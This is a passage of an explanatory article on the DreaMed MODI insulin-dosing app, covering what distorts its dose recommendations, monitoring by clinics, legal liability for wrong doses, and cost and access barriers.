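Even perfect data can lead to a bad dose if the patient's insulin needs have changed. The 2023 manual warns that the algorithm doesn't account for illness, hospital stays, steroids, other glucose-lowering drugs, extreme exercise, a major change of diet or holidays. It tells clinicians not to use a recommendation if any of these could have affected the past 21 days of data. With MODI, the patient has to know when such a rule applies.

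| Change | What the records show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Illness | High glucose day and night despite regular doses, or lows if the person isn't eating | Follow a sick-day plan, test for ketones if vomiting, and call before accepting an increase |
| Steroid tablets | Highs in the afternoon and evening, often with a much smaller rise by morning | Have a clinician set temporary doses and plan the cuts as the steroid dose falls |
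| A new or larger dose of a GLP-1 drug | Smaller rises after meals, then lows on unchanged insulin | Consider lowering insulin in advance and check readings weekly |
| Weight loss | A long run of dose reductions | Review the whole plan, including whether every mealtime dose is still needed |
| Failing kidneys | More lows, often many hours after the injection, without weight loss | Test kidney function and lower the doses promptly |

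The amount of past data the software uses determines how much a short illness distorts the dose, and for how long. Five days of flu are 24% of a three-week record but 71% of a one-week record. The longer record reduces the effect of those days but keeps them in the calculation for three weeks. DreaMed hasn't published the length of MODI's record, so a cautious patient should ask the clinic about any dose increase that follows an illness.

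GLP-1 drugs will probably cause the most trouble because so many people with type 2 diabetes take them. Suppose semaglutide reduces a person's basal requirement from 42 units to 28. If the software cuts the dose by 20% at a time, it needs two reductions to catch up, from 42 to 34 and then to 27. That could take two weeks with weekly changes, or four with the earlier product, which waits at least 14 days between recommendations. The patient may have lows throughout that time, and a clinician who starts the drug can prevent them by reducing insulin on the same day.

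MODIUS avoids most of this problem by requiring stable doses of diabetes and weight-loss drugs for four weeks before screening and throughout the trial, except for reductions made for safety. Its results will therefore show little about how well MODI doses insulin when a doctor starts a patient on semaglutide, which is common in ordinary practice.

Kidney failure is easier to miss because it develops slowly and causes no symptoms at first. Damaged kidneys clear insulin more slowly, so a dose that was right last year can become too large. An app may handle this well for a while by reducing the dose each time glucose runs low. But the falling dose is a reason for a blood test, even though it can look as if the diabetes is improving.

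### Travel and lost connections

According to the 2023 manual, clinicians should not use DreaMed's earlier software for 21 days after a patient changes time zone, because mismatched clocks can distort its recommendations. A sudden shift of every meal peak by the same number of hours is a sign of this mismatch. The patient should check the clock on each device and wait before accepting new doses.

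If MODI follows the 21-day rule, a patient who spends two weeks abroad and then flies home would go 35 days without a usable recommendation, and one who crosses time zones every two weeks would never get one. That would make MODI a poor choice for a flight attendant. Daylight saving time is less disruptive, because the earlier software leaves out only the day of the change and the day before.

A lost connection can be more urgent. If the daily upload fails, the patient keeps injecting the old dose, which is fine if the app would have raised it but dangerous if the app would have lowered it. In Dexcom's Smart Basal study, nearly all the recommendations that clinicians changed followed a data outage.

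The warning signs are a gap in the glucose trace and a plan with an old date. Patients should have their current doses on paper, along with a rule for reducing them after an episode of low blood sugar that the app hasn't recorded. They shouldn't guess at an increase to make up for a missed recommendation.

### What the clinic should check

The earlier product warns clinicians when the logged doses are inconsistent, don't match the plan or are too few to verify it. It can also base a change to the morning dose on only a few morning injections. For someone with type 2 diabetes, it needs a fasting reading on just six of the past 21 days, and it counts any reading between 4 a.m. and noon as fasting, which taken literally could include one after breakfast. A clinic that prescribes MODI should find out whether it applies the same minimum, and whether anyone apart from the patient receives the warnings.

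Without those warnings, the most useful sign is a dose that keeps rising while glucose doesn't fall. Three successive 20% increases raise a dose by 73%, from 30 units to 52, for example. If fasting glucose has hardly moved by then, the problem is probably something other than the dose. The patient may be missing injections, taking a steroid, using insulin left in a hot car, or injecting into lumps of scarred fat that absorb it poorly.

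A sensible schedule would be a call after the first dose change, a review of the sensor data and log at two and four weeks, and another review whenever the patient's health or medicines change. At each review, the clinician should look at time below 70 and below 54 separately for the night, since a whole-day average can hide lows like Ben's. The log should roughly match refills, and the basal dose should be plausible for the patient's weight. These checks take some of the time that automation is supposed to save, but much less than approving every dose would.

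The clinic should also watch for faults that affect more than one patient. The FDA publishes medical device recalls and keeps a public database of adverse-event reports, called MAUDE. The clinic may find a pattern in the reports, such as wrong doses after a software update, but can't tell from them how common it is, because many events go unreported and no one knows how many people were using the product. A clinician who suspects MODI contributed to a severe low should report the event to DreaMed and the FDA, with the software version, the log and the sensor trace.

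### Who answers for a wrong dose

If a patient is injured after following MODI's advice, American courts would probably examine what both the company and the prescriber did. FDA clearance doesn't automatically bar a lawsuit. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed state-law claims over a pacemaker cleared through a 510(k). It later blocked most such claims for devices with full premarket approval, which MODI doesn't have. DreaMed could still argue that the FDA's special controls override some claims. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product under liability law.

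A prescriber may still be responsible for a dose they never saw. Prescribing the app is a medical decision, and a patient could argue that the clinician ignored kidney disease, gave no instructions about steroids or failed to respond to a call about low blood sugar. With d-Nav or UpDoc, the clinician also chooses starting doses and limits, so a badly chosen limit could be the clinician's error. MODI doesn't need this setup, which moves more of that responsibility to DreaMed.

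Manufacturers of prescription products have traditionally been able to meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on. This reasoning fits poorly with an app that sends new doses straight to the patient, so a court might expect warnings about steroids or missed injections to appear in the app itself.

The case of the person who skipped three injections in ten shows how hard it could be to assign blame. DreaMed could point to the patient's false log entries. The patient could reply that the company knew people forget injections and should have designed the app to allow for that. Their lawyers would ask the doctor why nobody noticed the late refills. Clinicians can protect patients and themselves by writing down why they chose the app, what they told the patient to report and who at the clinic will respond.

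### Who pays, and who is left out

The Jerusalem Post names neither a price nor an insurer that covers MODI. Clearance lets DreaMed sell the app but doesn't require anyone to pay for it. A patient who already has a sensor covered by insurance may have to pay only for the app. Someone without a sensor would also need about two a month, even at Abbott's longest wear time of 15 days.

Medicare has covered CGMs for people on any insulin regimen since 2023. Coverage under Medicaid and private plans varies, and people without insurance may have to pay for everything. American clinics can bill for interpreting CGM data up to once a month, but an insurer may be reluctant to pay for both a clinician's review and an app marketed as not needing one.

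The phone is another barrier. The MODIUS trial requires iOS 17 or later, which rules out iPhones older than the 2018 models. Participants must also understand English well enough to use the trial's apps and satisfy investigators that they have the cognitive ability to take part. People whose skin reacts to adhesive can't join. The commercial app may come in other languages, but until DreaMed lists them, a clinic shouldn't assume that a patient who reads only Spanish can use it safely, since misreading an insulin dose is dangerous.

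A family member can help the patient use the app, but a helper who lives elsewhere may log doses that the patient never took. This could happen, for example, if a son records his father's injections based on what his father tells him by phone. The clinic should know who handles the app and teach that person how to recognize and treat low blood sugar.

People without a CGM may have other options. ADCES lists Insulia for those on basal insulin alone. d-Nav is for those who also take mealtime insulin, and Caffrey reported in 2019 that it could connect to any glucose meter that shares data through the cloud. A clinic should confirm that either is still available before relying on it. Someone on basal insulin with no smartphone can follow the ADA's rule of adding 2 units every three days with only a meter, a written target, a maximum dose and a phone number to call. A nurse can write the instructions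 in the patient's own language.
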